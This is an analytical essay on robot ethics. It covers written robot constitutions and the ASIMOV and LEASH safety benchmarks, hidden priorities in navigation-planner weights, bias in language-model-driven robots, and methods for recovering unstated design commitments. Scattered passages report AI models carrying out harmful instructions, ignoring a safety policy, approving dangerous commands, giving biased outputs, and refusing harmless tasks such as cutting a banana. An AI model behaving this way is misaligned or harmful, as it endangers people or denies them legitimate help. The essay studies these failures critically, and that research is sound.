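Roboticists interviewed in 2009 about building Asimov's laws into robots objected that the laws were in English and that nobody could program that. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) recall this objection and point out that language models have made it outdated. At Google DeepMind, they gave a model a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary sentences, along with a camera image, a description of the situation and a proposed instruction. The model then judged whether the instruction violated the constitution. It could also give a reason, cite the rule and suggest a safer instruction.

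In a live video test, someone proposed using a knife on whatever was on a chopping board. The model estimated a 0% chance of a violation when it was a banana and a 92% chance when it was a hand. For the hand, the model cited rule 29, "I should avoid harming living things".

Designers can write a constitution from the top down, starting with general principles such as Asimov's laws, or from the bottom up, starting with particular cases. Sermanet and colleagues favour the bottom-up approach. They took ordinary pictures of homes and offices and had a model propose a dangerous change to each, such as adding a chainsaw to the table. An image generator made the change, and the model wrote instructions for the new scene and rules to keep a robot from following the bad ones. One rule was never to point a running chainsaw at any living being. Software then merged thousands of these rules into shorter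 lists. In a further process, called "auto-amending", a model generated a case in which a rule would go wrong, such as a surgeon robot that may not injure anyone, and revised the rule to cover it.

Deriving rules from specific cases lets them account for details such as the setting. A factory may want its robots to freeze whenever people are around, but a hospital can't use a robot that does that. Someone or something still has to label which cases are bad, and here the model mostly did. The training set used to produce the rules has 288,421 instructions and no human labels. Sermanet and colleagues want people to review and edit every constitution before use, which people should do with rules produced this way.

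To test the constitutions, the team built the ASIMOV benchmark, which compares a model's verdicts with people's judgements of whether an instruction is undesirable. Without a constitution, Gemini 1.5 Pro's verdicts matched people's judgements 83.6% of the time. Asimov's three laws raised this to 85.1%, and a generated constitution of 128 rules, amended ten times, raised it to 87.7%. These gains are modest, and the model without a constitution was given a vaguer question. After ten rounds of amendment, agreement under Asimov's laws fell to 81.5%, lower than with no constitution.

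The benchmark also gives a rough idea of how much of the ethics is in the text. In a second test, the researchers told the model to swap its ideas of good and bad but still to follow its constitution strictly. A very short constitution about what a good person would do scored 88.8% in the normal test and only 61.3% in this one. The long constitution fell much less, to 80.9%. The short one had worked well because the model already had a decent idea of what a good person does, and nobody had written that idea down. (The headline result of 84.3% is the long constitution's average over both tests.)

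Judging a written description is easier for a model than acting in a room. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced a second version of the benchmark, based partly on hospital injury reports. The top models of September 2025 identified the most likely injury in a written scenario 92.3% of the time on average. On video, GPT-5 did 40% worse and Claude Opus 4.1 did 27% worse. Another test gave the models a rule about the robot's body and asked them to point to suitable objects in a picture. One such rule was a limit on how much the robot can lift, which it can follow only if it can tell which objects are too heavy. The models broke the rules they were given between 38.6% and 75% of the time.

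Google DeepMind uses other safeguards alongside written rules. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes several layers of safety, including separate low-level systems that avoid collisions. In July 2026 the company added a third benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic. It measures whether a model refuses unsafe commands to the robot's motor software and whether it asks a person for help when uncertain (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the newest model stops a humanoid robot when a person is nearby and restarts it once the area is clear. Someone has to set the distance that counts as nearby, and a robot that helps people out of bed would need a different setting.

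The most recent test combines written rules with a filter much like Arkin's. In *LEASH*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) first let six current models control a robot arm without extra safeguards, on up to 92 simulated tasks and 13 physical ones. Depending on the model, between 9% and 77% of runs were harmful. Claude Opus 5.5 dropped a phone into a bowl of water as instructed, and GPT-6 Astra carried a cup of milk over a power strip. The researchers then gave a written safety policy to both the planning model and a separate model that checks its proposals. The checker scores each task, each action and each release or pouring movement from 0 to 1, and the software blocks anything that doesn't score above a threshold.

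In simulation, GPT-6 Astra's rate of harm fell from 11.2% to zero over 276 runs. Gemini 4 Argon's fell only from 9.1% to 5.8%, partly because in some runs it did not seem to follow the policy. On the physical arm, four of the models did no harm in 13 runs each. That is encouraging but weak evidence, because a robot that did harm in one run out of five would still have about a 5% chance of doing none in 13 runs.

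Zhu and colleagues count potential harm as harm, so carrying a knife over someone's hand is a failure even if the knife never falls. They never count doing nothing as harm. On the physical arm, none of those four models managed to hand a person a small knife or move a cleaver safely around a hand, with or without the policy. Many trials never reached the required movement. Inaction may be the better outcome in a kitchen, but a nurse who needs scissors is worse off without them, and the rate of harm doesn't include that loss.

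### What "do not harm insects" leaves open

The gaps are easiest to see in a short rule. Suppose the designers of a vacuum cleaner like LADYBIRD write the rule "do not harm insects" and give it to a programmer.

The programmer first needs a list of the animals the rule covers. Taken literally, the rule protects flies, which LADYBIRD sucks up, but doesn't cover spiders and woodlice, which aren't insects. It also protects clothes moths, which few owners will want to spare. A reader can learn much more about the robot's priorities from any list that suits the owners than from the rule.

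Harm has to be defined as something the software can compute, and the easiest definition is an insect entering the nozzle. Under that definition, a robot that tears off a beetle's leg with its brush has followed the rule. Bendel considers collecting ladybirds in a separate container so that the owner can release them outside, which would let the robot keep working but might injure some of them. Collecting them would break the rule every time if harm means entering the nozzle, but only occasionally if it means death.

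The rule also gives no way to weigh one creature against another. For example, a ladybird that the owner carries into the garden will eat aphids, which are insects too. Nor does the rule cover the resident whose jumper the moths eat.

The programmer must also choose how far ahead the robot looks. If it looks 10 seconds ahead, as Winfield's robot did, it finds no harm in sparing a moth. If it could look three months ahead, it might find that the moth had laid eggs in the wardrobe and the owner had sprayed them, killing far more insects than if the robot had sucked up the moth. Under the same rule, the robot should then kill the moth. Looking further ahead isn't always better, because a prediction about next spring is mostly guesswork, but any limit the programmer chooses will determine what the robot does in some cases.

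Finally, the robot can only spare what it detects. A sensor that looks for red will miss the black varieties of ladybird, and ladybird larvae look nothing like the adults. Even good image recognition gives only a probability, *p*, that the speck ahead is an insect. Let *h* be how bad it is to kill an insect and *s* how bad it is to interrupt the cleaning. Stopping is better when

*p* × *h* > *s*, or in other words when *p* > *s*/*h*.

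If the probabilities are accurate, a programmer who makes the robot stop above 0.8 has in effect set *s*/*h* to 0.8. Killing an insect then counts as only 1.25 times as bad as one interruption, whereas with a threshold of 0.1 it counts as 10 times as bad. A working vacuum cleaner can't follow the rule as an absolute prohibition, even though it sounds like one. That would require a threshold of zero, and the robot would then stop for every crumb, because it can never be quite certain that a crumb isn't an insect.

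A language model would fill all these gaps from its training, which saves people the work of choosing, but the designers may not learn how it has filled them until a case comes up. During the video test at Google DeepMind, the model flagged cutting an egg as a problem because it classified the egg as a living thing under rule 29. Sermanet and colleagues decline to call this an error, since people also disagree about whether an egg counts as a living thing.

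### The case for stating a robot's ethics

Outsiders can inspect a stated rule even if it is incomplete. Anyone who reads LADYBIRD's design can see that it kills flies, whereas the hospital porter's priority between courtesy and speed was visible only in its source code.

Inspection can include formal proof. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) adapted an existing method for verifying software agents to check that a consequence engine selects the most ethical of its available options. To do so, they had to replace the numerical scores with logical comparisons of how severe each outcome was and whether a human or a robot suffered it. As *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) points out, they verified a reimplementation of the system. The proof therefore covers the logic of the choice, but not the e-puck robots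 or the assumption that people turn away when a robot approaches.

Stated rules also make disputes easier to settle. Bendel's notes let a buyer see the reason for each branch and object to it. Without the notes, a buyer who dislikes what the robot does can't tell whether the behavior is a deliberate policy or an accident.

Perhaps the biggest advantage of stated rules is that people can correct them. In the same video test, the model once refused to allow a banana to be cut, citing rule 35's protection of fragile items. The refusal was silly, but the citation showed the researchers where to start, and they could rewrite one sentence without retraining anything. They would still have to check that the new sentence worked, since a model's stated reason may not be the real one. The advantage shrinks as the text grows. The 128 amended rules in the best-scoring constitution run to nearly 300,000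 characters, about the length of a short novel, and few people will read that much to find the cause of one refusal.

### The case against

Vanderelst and Winfield's conclusions from the shell game changed over time. *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2016), an earlier version of their paper, still advocated ethical robots, as long as legislation prevented their misuse. By 2018 they had serious doubts about putting ethical decision-making into robots such as driverless cars at all. In Robohub's *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (2018), Winfield wrote that two years earlier he had thought the benefits outweighed the risks, but that he was no longer sure. Both versions of the paper used the same experiment, so the change came from their judgement of the risks.

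Vanderelst and Winfield list three risks of giving robots explicit ethical rules. A dishonest manufacturer could build in subtly bad behaviour for profit. An owner or technician could choose the wrong settings, by mistake or on purpose. Worst of all, hackers could change the rules for a whole fleet of cars. Vanderelst and Winfield think robots with explicit ethics are uniquely vulnerable to hackers because a small number of rules governs so much of what they do. Encryption would help, and so would having the robot check its rules against a secure server and run without them if the check fails, but they doubt that either would stop a determined attacker.

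Their remedy for bad settings is to have no adjustable settings, which conflicts with the case for letting people correct the rules. Fixed rules prevent meddling, but they also prevent the owner of a LADYBIRD from telling it to spare spiders. One compromise is to let owners add protections but not remove them. This would suit LADYBIRDs better than cars, because a car that protects one person more may protect another less.

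The argument from hacking is also weaker than it seems. If an attacker flips the sign of the porter's weight for entering a patient's space, the robot will seek patients out, even though nobody called that weight ethical. In the shell game, the danger came from the robot's ability to predict what a person will do, and robots that move among people need some of that ability anyway. Vanderelst and Winfield are right that a clearly stated rule helps an attacker find where to look, but it also helps an inspector.

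Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins raise a more basic objection in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), arguing that nobody has given a good reason to build machines that reason morally. A machine can have a role in a morally serious setting, such as a hospital, without making moral judgements. If the aim is to prevent harm, they say, the right word is safety, and calling machines moral only encourages people to trust them with decisions that people should make themselves. They want companies to stop selling robots with supposed ethical reasoning until somebody justifies it.

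Formosa and Ryan, who wrote *Making Moral Machines* largely in reply, conclude that there are still strong reasons to develop such machines responsibly. A narrower answer is that designers can write down a robot's priorities without handing moral reasoning over to the machine, which is what van Wynsberghe and Robbins object to. LADYBIRD's tree, for example, does no reasoning. A robot instructed to keep people safe still needs priorities. In Winfield's experiment with two proxies, both were in danger and the robot could usually save only one, so that instruction would not have determined which one to save.

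Amanda Sharkey, in *Can We Program or Train Robots to Be Good?* (2017), doubts that robots are competent enough for situations that demand moral understanding, and thinks it is more responsible to keep them out of such situations. She argues that the robots people have called ethical work only in very restricted settings, and that much of what they do is better described as safety. Current models with a written policy and a filter do much less harm than Sharkey might have expected, but they still can't be relied on to pass someone a knife. Her advice is sound for weapons and for robots that would have to choose between patients. It is harder to apply to the porter, because a hospital that buys a robot to move laundry doesn't think it is buying moral competence, yet the robot will still meet the patient with the walking frame.

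## How technical choices carry unstated ethical commitments

When a porter robot meets a patient, it acts on priorities that quite possibly nobody remembers choosing. As an intern at Heemskerk Innovative Technology, Landuyt looked for such priorities in the navigation software of PAL Robotics' Tiago, a wheeled robot with arms. Heemskerk is a Dutch firm of 10 to 20 people with a background in nuclear technology and remote-controlled machines, and it is expanding into healthcare.

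Landuyt wanted to help engineers use care-centred value sensitive design, a method in which designers study how people give care and turn the values they find into technical requirements. Van Wynsberghe (2013) had used it in *A method for integrating ethics into the design of robots* to propose a robot that tests the urine of children with cancer. Landuyt objects that the method goes straight from describing a robot to evaluating it, skipping the coding in between, where engineers make most of the small decisions.

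Landuyt first suspected that engineers didn't care enough about ethics, but interviews with 19 people, including four of the firm's engineers, suggested otherwise. The engineers wanted the robot to help patients, but they couldn't measure a patient's experience the way they could measure a payload. Few engineers would tell a colleague that they didn't care about patients, so their stated good intentions are weak evidence. One engineer's admission that during technical work "you don't really think about [the values] that much" is more telling.

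Engineers and nurses used the same words for different things. Nurses called a robot responsive if patients started talking back to it, while engineers called it responsive if it clicked when somebody pressed a button. An engineer could therefore in good faith satisfy a written requirement for responsiveness by adding a click.

### Defaults that nobody chose

Engineers seldom write navigation software from scratch. The standard choice for a robot like Tiago is Nav2, a free package that other developers maintain. Landuyt argues that such packages make efficiency the default aim, so a team that sets no other priority adopts this one without deciding to.

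Nav2's documentation shows how easily that can happen. The default weights for one of its planners (not the one Landuyt tested) are 4.0 for staying within the robot's movement limits and 3.0 for facing the right way at the goal. A team can change both weights but has little reason to look at them if the robot reaches its goal without trouble.

In Landuyt's simulations, the standard planner prioritized a short route and avoiding collisions. "Efficiency" is too simple a name for this, since a robot that freezes when someone blocks its way is hardly efficient. The planner also drove almost straight at people and swerved at the last moment. A late swerve could frighten a patient without raising the path's cost, because the cost function had no term for fright. Leaving out a term has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero, but an auditor who examines only the weights in the code will miss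 the omission.

### What a ratio of 5.5 means

Landuyt compared the standard planner with one based on Social Momentum, which Christoforos Mavrogiannis and colleagues developed. In this method, a robot should show early which side it will pass a person on and then keep to that side. The inherited code with the two unexplained weights, −11.0 (a negative cost, and so a reward) and 2.0, belonged to this planner. Landuyt took the ratio of their sizes, 5.5, to be the importance of politeness relative to efficiency.

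That conclusion doesn't follow from the weights alone. A planner compares paths, so a term affects the choice only as far as it differs between them. If a term adds 100 to the cost of every path, the robot does exactly what it would have done without it. A fairer measure is

influence of a term = size of its weight × (its highest value − its lowest value among the candidate paths)

The same two weights can then give very different priorities:

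| Range of the momentum term | Range of the progress term | Influence of each | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 11 to 2 | Politeness counts 5.5 times as much |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.1 to 2 | Progress counts 1.8 times as much |
| 1 | 0.1 | 11 to 0.2 | Politeness counts 55 times as much |

Landuyt doesn't report how much either term varied, so the figure of 5.5 depends on the assumption in the first row. Reading the weights directly would also mean, oddly, that politeness counts 2.2 times as much as not driving into a wall, because the same code gives walls and other fixed obstacles a weight of 5.0.

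The code is also more complicated than a pair of weights. At each step of a candidate path, the planner calculates a quantity called angular momentum, whose sign shows on which side the robot and the person are passing. If the sign stays the same, the path receives a reward of 11 times the size of the momentum. If the sign flips, the path receives a flat penalty of 10. When the momentum is only 0.05, the reward for keeping to one side is 0.55, but the penalty for switching is still 10. In that case, nearly all the pressure to keep to one side comes from the flat penalty, which the ratio of 5.5 leaves out.

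It isn't even clear that the term measures politeness. Suppose the robot and a person pass in opposite directions with a sideways gap of *d* metres between them, at speeds *v*ᵣ and *v*ₚ. If the planner measures positions from the midpoint between them, Landuyt's formula gives the momentum a size of

*L* = *d* × (*v*ᵣ + *v*ₚ) / 2

This term rewards the robot for leaving a wider gap, which sounds polite, but also for moving faster. If a patient walks at 0.5 metres per second and the gap is one metre, the robot earns 4.95 per step for passing her at 0.4 metres per second and only 3.85 for slowing to 0.2. The reward also rises with the person's speed. Passing a nurse who is rushing at 2 metres per second earns 13.2, so this term affects the robot's treatment of the nurse more than its treatment of the patient. One of Landuyt's code listings leaves out the person's speed, however, so this last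 effect may not have occurred in practice. In the simulations the robot did slow down near people, so other terms presumably outweighed this one.

The weights set some priority between courtesy and speed. Identifying that priority would require recording how each term varied across the candidate paths in a real corridor.

### Limits on movement

The planner could choose only speeds from 0 to 0.4 metres per second. A limit like this is stricter than any weight, because no other benefit can outweigh it. The robot would need at least 50 seconds to cover Landuyt's 20-metre simulated corridor, even if it were carrying blood for an emergency.

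The minimum speed of zero also matters, because it means the robot can't reverse. If it meets a patient where there is no room to pass, it can turn or wait but can't back up, so the patient may have to. Landuyt's interview script included a question for nurses about whether a cleaning robot should back up if it is in the path of an emergency. This planner's speed range already made that impossible, and the thesis gives no reason for the limit.

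A different file caps the robot's speed at 0.5 metres per second. That cap never takes effect, because the planner can't command more than 0.4. An inspector who found only this file would report the wrong limit.

Tiago's base can slide sideways without turning, which saves time. But people judge where a robot is going partly from the way it turns, and in testing the sliding made Tiago hard to predict. Landuyt therefore had the planner treat the robot as a machine that can only drive forward and turn. Because the thesis states this reason, the restriction is part of the design's explicit ethics. If an engineer had added the same restriction only to simplify the mathematics, the robot would move in exactly the same way, but the restriction would be part of the design's implicit ethics.

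### Simulated people whom the scanner could not detect

Engineers test navigation software in simulation before they let a robot near patients. In Gazebo, the simulator that Landuyt used, animated people appeared on the screen, but the robot's simulated laser scanner often failed to detect them. An engineer could then see the robot drive along a busy corridor while its software registered an empty one, and the weight that the cost function gave to courtesy had no effect.

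Landuyt fixed this with a program that reads each person's true position from the simulator 100 times a second and passes it to the planner. The fix involved further choices. The program identifies people only by names that begin with "human". The default configuration tracks two people, so the momentum term doesn't account for a third unless somebody raises that number. One of Landuyt's own test scenes contains three people.

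The simulated people also walked along fixed paths and never reacted to the robot, even when about to collide with it. Landuyt acknowledges that this made the robot solely responsible for avoiding collisions. It also means the simulations couldn't test the main reason for using Social Momentum, which is that people are supposed to see which side the robot has chosen and adjust.

### Two planners and twenty people

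The planners still differed in the simulations. Landuyt measured jerk, or how abruptly acceleration changes, and set 5 metres per second cubed as the limit for comfort. In the two everyday scenes, a busy hallway and a narrow pass, median jerk was about 12 to 14 for the standard planner and about 3 to 4 for Social Momentum. In the narrow pass, however, Social Momentum typically travelled 15 metres for every 10 metres of straight-line distance, compared with 12 for the standard planner.

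Social Momentum, the supposedly polite planner, also often came within 0.45 metres of people, a distance that the anthropologist Edward Hall classed as intimate. The standard planner generally kept farther away in the busy hallway. If politeness had counted 5.5 times as much as progress, Social Momentum would probably have given people more room. The close passes may have another cause, though. Unlike the standard planner, Social Momentum had no map of the building, and Landuyt reports that it struggled with walls.

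Landuyt then showed videos of both planners to 20 people, including nurses, managers, engineers and a doctor. A third scene showed a nurse rushing toward the robot in an emergency. According to Landuyt, hospital staff preferred the standard planner because it was predictable, while care-home staff preferred Social Momentum because they saw its swerves as attentive. The same behaviour could therefore seem competent in one place and rude in another.

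The individual choices, which the thesis lists for 16 of the 20 people, support only the first half of this. These are the numbers who chose Social Momentum:

| Where they were from | Busy hallway | Narrow pass | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital (6 people) | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Care home (7 people) | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Clinic or disability care (3 people) | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Most care-home respondents chose the standard planner in both everyday scenes. Even if the four people missing from the list all came from care homes and always chose Social Momentum, the standard planner would still have led 6 to 5 among care-home respondents in the narrow pass. The difference between hospital and care home in the busy hallway could easily be chance. If the four people who chose Social Momentum there were spread at random among the 13 listed respondents, at least three would be from the care home about a third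 of the time.

People's preferences differed much more clearly between scenes. Only 2 of 16 people chose Social Momentum in the narrow pass, but 14 chose it in the emergency. Landuyt recommends separate settings for hospitals and care homes, but these answers suggest a robot in a single hospital may need to change its behaviour several times a day.

Landuyt's recommended settings also contradict each other. In one part of the thesis, Landuyt recommends a small safety margin around obstacles for a hospital robot and a large one for a care-home robot, but in another part recommends the reverse. Landuyt also recommends that the hospital robot average more than 0.8 metres per second, twice the highest speed that the Social Momentum planner allowed. An engineer who used these guidelines as the ethical specification would have to decide which of the conflicting recommendations to ignore.

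The study is therefore weak evidence of what patients and staff want, because it covers only one firm, one robot and a small group of people who watched videos. The findings about the code are much stronger, because a single unexplained number is enough to prove that a commitment can arise in this way, and anyone can check that line of code. They don't establish how common this is, and Landuyt found the weights in research code, not in a product already used in hospitals.

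Similar choices occur outside the planner. *Responsible Robotics* (Vekhter and Biswas, 2023) describes a delivery robot that estimates its location by keeping many guesses, called particles, and discarding those that don't match its sensor readings. Using fewer particles saves computing power, but the robot may then mistake a neighbour's driveway for the customer's and leave a sensitive package there. The engineer who reduced the number was thinking about computing power, but in effect accepted a greater risk to the customer's privacy.

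### Commitments that come from training data

A robot that runs on a trained model may have no line of code like the one with −11.0. Training adjusts the model's parameters, often billions of them, until its output fits a large set of examples, and no single parameter sets how much a patient's space counts against a late delivery. The robot still passes a patient at some distance. Suppose a firm trains its robot on recordings of human porters who were short of time and hurried past patients. The robot will tend to hurry past them too, although nobody at the firm decided that it should.

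Language models learn largely from what people have written, including about one another. Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, tested how this could affect a robot. They gave two models unfinished sentences about a robot's decision, such as whether to stand close to a person, at a moderate distance or far away, and calculated the probability each model assigned to each ending. The robot would act on the most probable ending. They changed only the description of the person between tests, so any difference in the answer came from the description.

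GPT-3.5 predicted that an autistic person would want the robot to stay far away, and predicted this for no one else. It also assigned low trust to blind people as partners in factory work. Mistral 7B assigned a probability of at least 0.7 to a "high" security rating for Muslims and Palestinians. Both models gave low rescue priority to people described as white or able-bodied. Azeem and colleagues regard that result as mostly positive, because disasters tend to hit other groups harder. Whether or not they are right, the result amounts to a policy on whom to rescue first that no rescue service wrote.

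GPT-3.5 predicted that the room of a "gypsy" person would be dirty, but not the room of a "Romani" person. The two words refer to the same people, and many Romani people consider the first a slur. The difference almost certainly comes from how writers used the two words in the training text.

These are old models, so the results don't show what a current one would do. The results also apply only if the description reaches the model. If a porter's software passes on only that a person is three metres ahead, the model can't treat her differently because of her religion. What the software passes on is therefore another technical choice with ethical consequences. Lindahl (2025), writing for Carnegie Mellon University, reports that in separate safety tests every model approved at least one command that could have caused serious harm. The researchers want independent safety certification of the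 kind used in aviation and medicine.

More recent work suggests that choosing a model also means choosing what the robot will detect about people. In *Evaluating Social Reasoning in Embodied Vision-Language Models*, Weiner and Korpan (2026) tested a Gemini model made for robots on recordings of real encounters between people and robots. It was better than GPT-4o-mini, a general-purpose model, at detecting when the robot had made a mistake, but worse at detailed social judgements. A firm that chose it for detecting mistakes would also get its weaker social judgement. Weiner and Korpan can't say whether the specialised training caused the difference, because the models come from different companies. They also point out that robots sharing one model may all misread people in the same way.

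Bias can enter before a robot makes any decision about a person. Azeem and colleagues cite audits in which person-detection software was more likely to miss children, women and people with darker skin. *Humanoid Factors* (2026) warns that humanoid robots may inherit such biases and respond less accurately to some people than to others. Suppose a porter's cost function treats everyone alike, but its camera software misses 1 in 100 adults and 5 in 100 children. The robot will fail to make room for children five times as often as it does for adults. An inspector could read every weight in the cost function without discovering this, just as the weights in Landuyt's planner did not show that the simulated people were missing.

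Training data can also determine which customs a robot treats as normal. Markelius (2024), in *An Empirical Design Justice Approach to Identifying Ethical Considerations*, cites research in which language models' representation of the average human was skewed toward people from Western, educated and rich societies. If a porter robot relies on such a model to judge how much space people prefer, its estimate may suit some patients on a ward better than others.

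Commitments in a trained model are harder to correct. An engineer who dislikes the −11.0 can change it and rerun the simulation the same afternoon. A firm using a trained model can hide personal details from it, add written rules or retrain it on other examples. Each of these changes affects more than the priority somebody objected to, so the firm has to retest the rest of the robot's behaviour.

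### Whether machines can hold values

Some philosophers would reject the idea that weights and parameters carry ethical commitments. In *"Guns Don't Kill, People Kill"* (2014), Joseph Pitt argues that technology is neutral because values are what move people to act, so only people can have them. According to a well-known story, the New York planner Robert Moses built low bridges over the parkways so that buses, and with them poor and Black passengers, couldn't reach the beaches. Pitt asks where the value appears on the blueprint, which contains only heights and materials. He also sees no principled way to decide whose values a large project embodies, since many people with different values contribute to it.

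In *Can Technology Embody Values?* (2014), Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes reply to Pitt that an artefact embodies a value if people designed it for that value and its design can actually help to achieve it. A sea dike embodies safety because engineers built it to protect people from floods and it can do so. Side effects, whether harmful or helpful, don't count as embodied values. This reply is sensible because it makes the value depend on the designers' purpose as well as on the object, so the value need not be visible in the dike's concrete.

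Van de Poel and Kroes's account covers only part of what Landuyt found. Mavrogiannis and colleagues designed the Social Momentum planner to make robots easier for people to read, so it may well embody that value. But nobody designed it to give courtesy any particular priority over progress, so the account doesn't count that priority as an embodied value. Nor does it count GPT-3.5's different treatment of "gypsy" and "Romani" as one.

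Michael Klenk, in *How Do Technological Artefacts Embody Moral Values?* (2021), objects to basing an artefact's values on its designers' intentions, because outsiders often can't find out what those intentions were and because such an account doesn't let the values change later. He looks at what an artefact makes people more likely to do in given circumstances. A robot porter that can't reverse makes it more likely that a patient will step back, whatever its designers had in mind. Klenk's account fits the unplanned cases much better. Its weakness is that any object makes countless actions more likely, and most of them have no ethical interest.

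The idea of an ethical commitment is compatible with all three positions. The patient values her space and the ward's staff value their deliveries, and the design determines how much of one it gives up for the other, so the robot itself doesn't have to value anything. Pitt could accept this without giving up his thesis. The idea also doesn't depend on anyone's intentions, so it covers inherited weights and training data. Because it applies only where things that people value conflict, it excludes most of the trivial effects that are a problem for Klenk's account.

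Van de Poel and Kroes would be right to object that defining commitments this way puts a safety limit that engineers argued over for weeks in the same category as a number somebody typed to make a demonstration work. Anyone who wants to praise or blame the engineers needs to know which it was, and can't learn that from the commitment alone. Another drawback is that the definition makes commitments depend on where the robot is. In a warehouse with no people, the −11.0 settles no conflict, but the same software acquires a commitment about patients when somebody installs it in a hospital.

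## Recovering commitments from documents, designers and accident records

A design has an ethical commitment only where things people value conflict, so an inspector looking for one should start with the conflicts rather than the code. Reconstruction means working out the commitments that nobody stated. An inspector can do much of it from code, manuals, interviews and accident records, without watching the robot move.

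### Five steps

1. List the conflicts that the robot can meet, including those its makers never discussed.
2. For each conflict, find the choice that settles it, which may be a weight, a limit, a default or a missing term.
3. Find out what else the designers could have chosen at the time, and what it would have cost them.
4. State the priority that the choice implies, compared with those alternatives.
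5. Look for evidence against that statement.

The porter's speed range rules out reversing, so a patient who meets it where there is no room to pass has to back up. The obvious alternative is to let the robot reverse slowly, so the design seems to treat the robot's progress as more important than the patient's effort. But the inspector might then learn that the robot has no rear sensor and that reversing would have endangered anybody behind it. In that case, the limit protects one person at another's expense. An inspector who stopped at step four would have accused the engineers of not caring about patients.

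Step three is easy to skip, but the other steps depend on it because a choice is evidence of a priority only when compared with something else the designers could have done. If the porter's motors can't turn backwards, the speed range in the software is not evidence of the designers' priorities, and the inspector has to ask about the choice of motors.

The choice that settles a conflict can be very hard to spot. Dignum, Dignum and colleagues write in *Design for Values for Social Robot Architectures* that programmers often decide how a robot picks between possible plans, sometimes by the order in which they list the plans in a file. If "continue delivery" is on line 10 and "wait for the person" is on line 11, the robot may put deliveries first because a programmer listed that plan first.

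### Where the steps come from

These steps combine three older ideas, none of which was originally about robots.

The first is from Madeleine Akrich, a French sociologist of technology. In a 1992 essay, quoted in *Notes on "The De-scription of Technical Objects"*, she wrote that designers imagine people with particular tastes, competences and motives, and build that vision into the object. She called the result a "script". An inspector can work backwards from the object by asking what sort of people would have to be around for it to work well. The porter that can't reverse works well among people who can step back quickly, which a patient with a walking frame can't do. Where the imagined person and the real one differ, there is probably a conflict to add to the list in step one.

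In *Disclosive computer ethics*, the philosopher Philip Brey (2000) objected that computer ethics studied only practices that people already found controversial. He wanted researchers to uncover morally opaque practices, which matter morally but which people don't generally recognise as controversial. The porter's −11.0 is a good example of moral opacity. Brey (2009) later clarified that finding values in a computer system doesn't imply that the system is a moral agent or deserves blame.

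Brey suggested starting from four values: justice, autonomy, democracy and privacy. A reply, *Disclosive computer ethics?*, objects that his approach merely shifts attention to the issues Brey considers important. The objection has some merit, because an inspector who considered only those four values at the hospital might write at length about the porter robot's camera and never notice that the robot frightens people.

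A longer list of values helps, but every list has gaps. Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale (2025), in *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions*, narrowed 734 papers to 43 and listed the values they discussed. They then asked two focus groups of technology ethics experts to check the results, and built a web tool for designers called the HRI Value Compass. Their initial list includes kindness and honour as well as privacy and autonomy. The same value can count both for and against a robot. Under "connectedness", for instance, a robot can provide companionship but can also replace human contact. All 43 papers came from researchers working in North America or Western Europe, and the review excluded service robots such as the porter. The best way to supplement any list is to ask patients and nurses what bothers them.

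The third idea is Ibo van de Poel's value hierarchy. Designers start with a value, derive norms from it, and turn the norms into requirements precise enough to build from. Each level exists for the sake of the one above. For example, the value of safety might lead to the norm "do not injure anyone in a collision", which might lead to the requirement "never exceed 0.4 metres per second". Dignum and colleagues recommend a similar process for social robots and want designers to keep each requirement traceable to the value behind it.

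If nobody kept such a record, the inspector has to read the hierarchy from the bottom up, which is much less certain. The same speed limit could serve the norm "do not startle patients", and with it the value of dignity, or the norm "make the battery last a full shift", which is about cost. Further details can help narrow down the reason. If the limit also applies in an empty corridor at night, avoiding fright can't be the whole reason. If the limit falls when the robot carries a heavier load, preventing injury becomes a more likely reason. If the details don't settle the question, the inspector should claim only that the design gives up some speed for some other purpose.

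### Asking the designers

Studies of roboticists suggest that asking the person who entered a number why it is there works less well than one would hope, even though it should be the easiest way to find out.

In *Integrating Roboticist Values into a Value Sensitive Design Framework for Humanoid Robots*, Cheon and Su analysed 27 interviews with pioneers of humanoid robotics from an existing oral-history collection of more than 90. They found very little about values or ethics. The value that came up most was safety, usually meaning not physically hurting the user. Seventeen of the 27 had come to robotics by chance or by gradually widening their research. These interviews are weak evidence that roboticists don't think about ethics, because the original interviewers had asked about their youth, careers and hopes for the field. Cheon and Su also acknowledge that oral histories may pass over personal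 philosophies.

For *Toward a pragmatic and social engineering ethics*, Sorenson (2019) spent five months with the engineers, programmers and factory managers of a Danish project building an industrial robot cell, and asked about ethics. One robotics engineer mimed ticking a box and said ethics was "not relevant". Others took it to mean physical safety, which regulations already covered, or job losses, which somebody else had already decided on.

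The answers changed when Sorenson came back with stories about robots that had affected workers, and the engineers told stories of their own. In a shipyard, workers had sabotaged a robot that welded pipe joints because they earned more for those difficult welds than for simple ones. At a sheet-metal firm, workers were still typing in measurements by hand three years after a consultant had automated the task, because they felt that this was where they added value. The engineers already knew about these conflicts, which are what an inspector needs for step one, so it seems better to ask designers about incidents than about values.

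Designers' accounts of who decided something also need checking. Sorenson found that software developers held the system integrators responsible for ethical outcomes, while the integrators pointed to the customer and the customer to the government. Most of them described an orderly process of making decisions first and carrying them out later, but in practice they kept reopening decisions, even about the indicator lights on the robot cell. An engineer who says that the customer's specification settled everything may be sincere but wrong. Sorenson studied a single project and meant her questions to be provocative, but the mismatch between what the engineers described and what she watched them do doesn't depend on her opinions.

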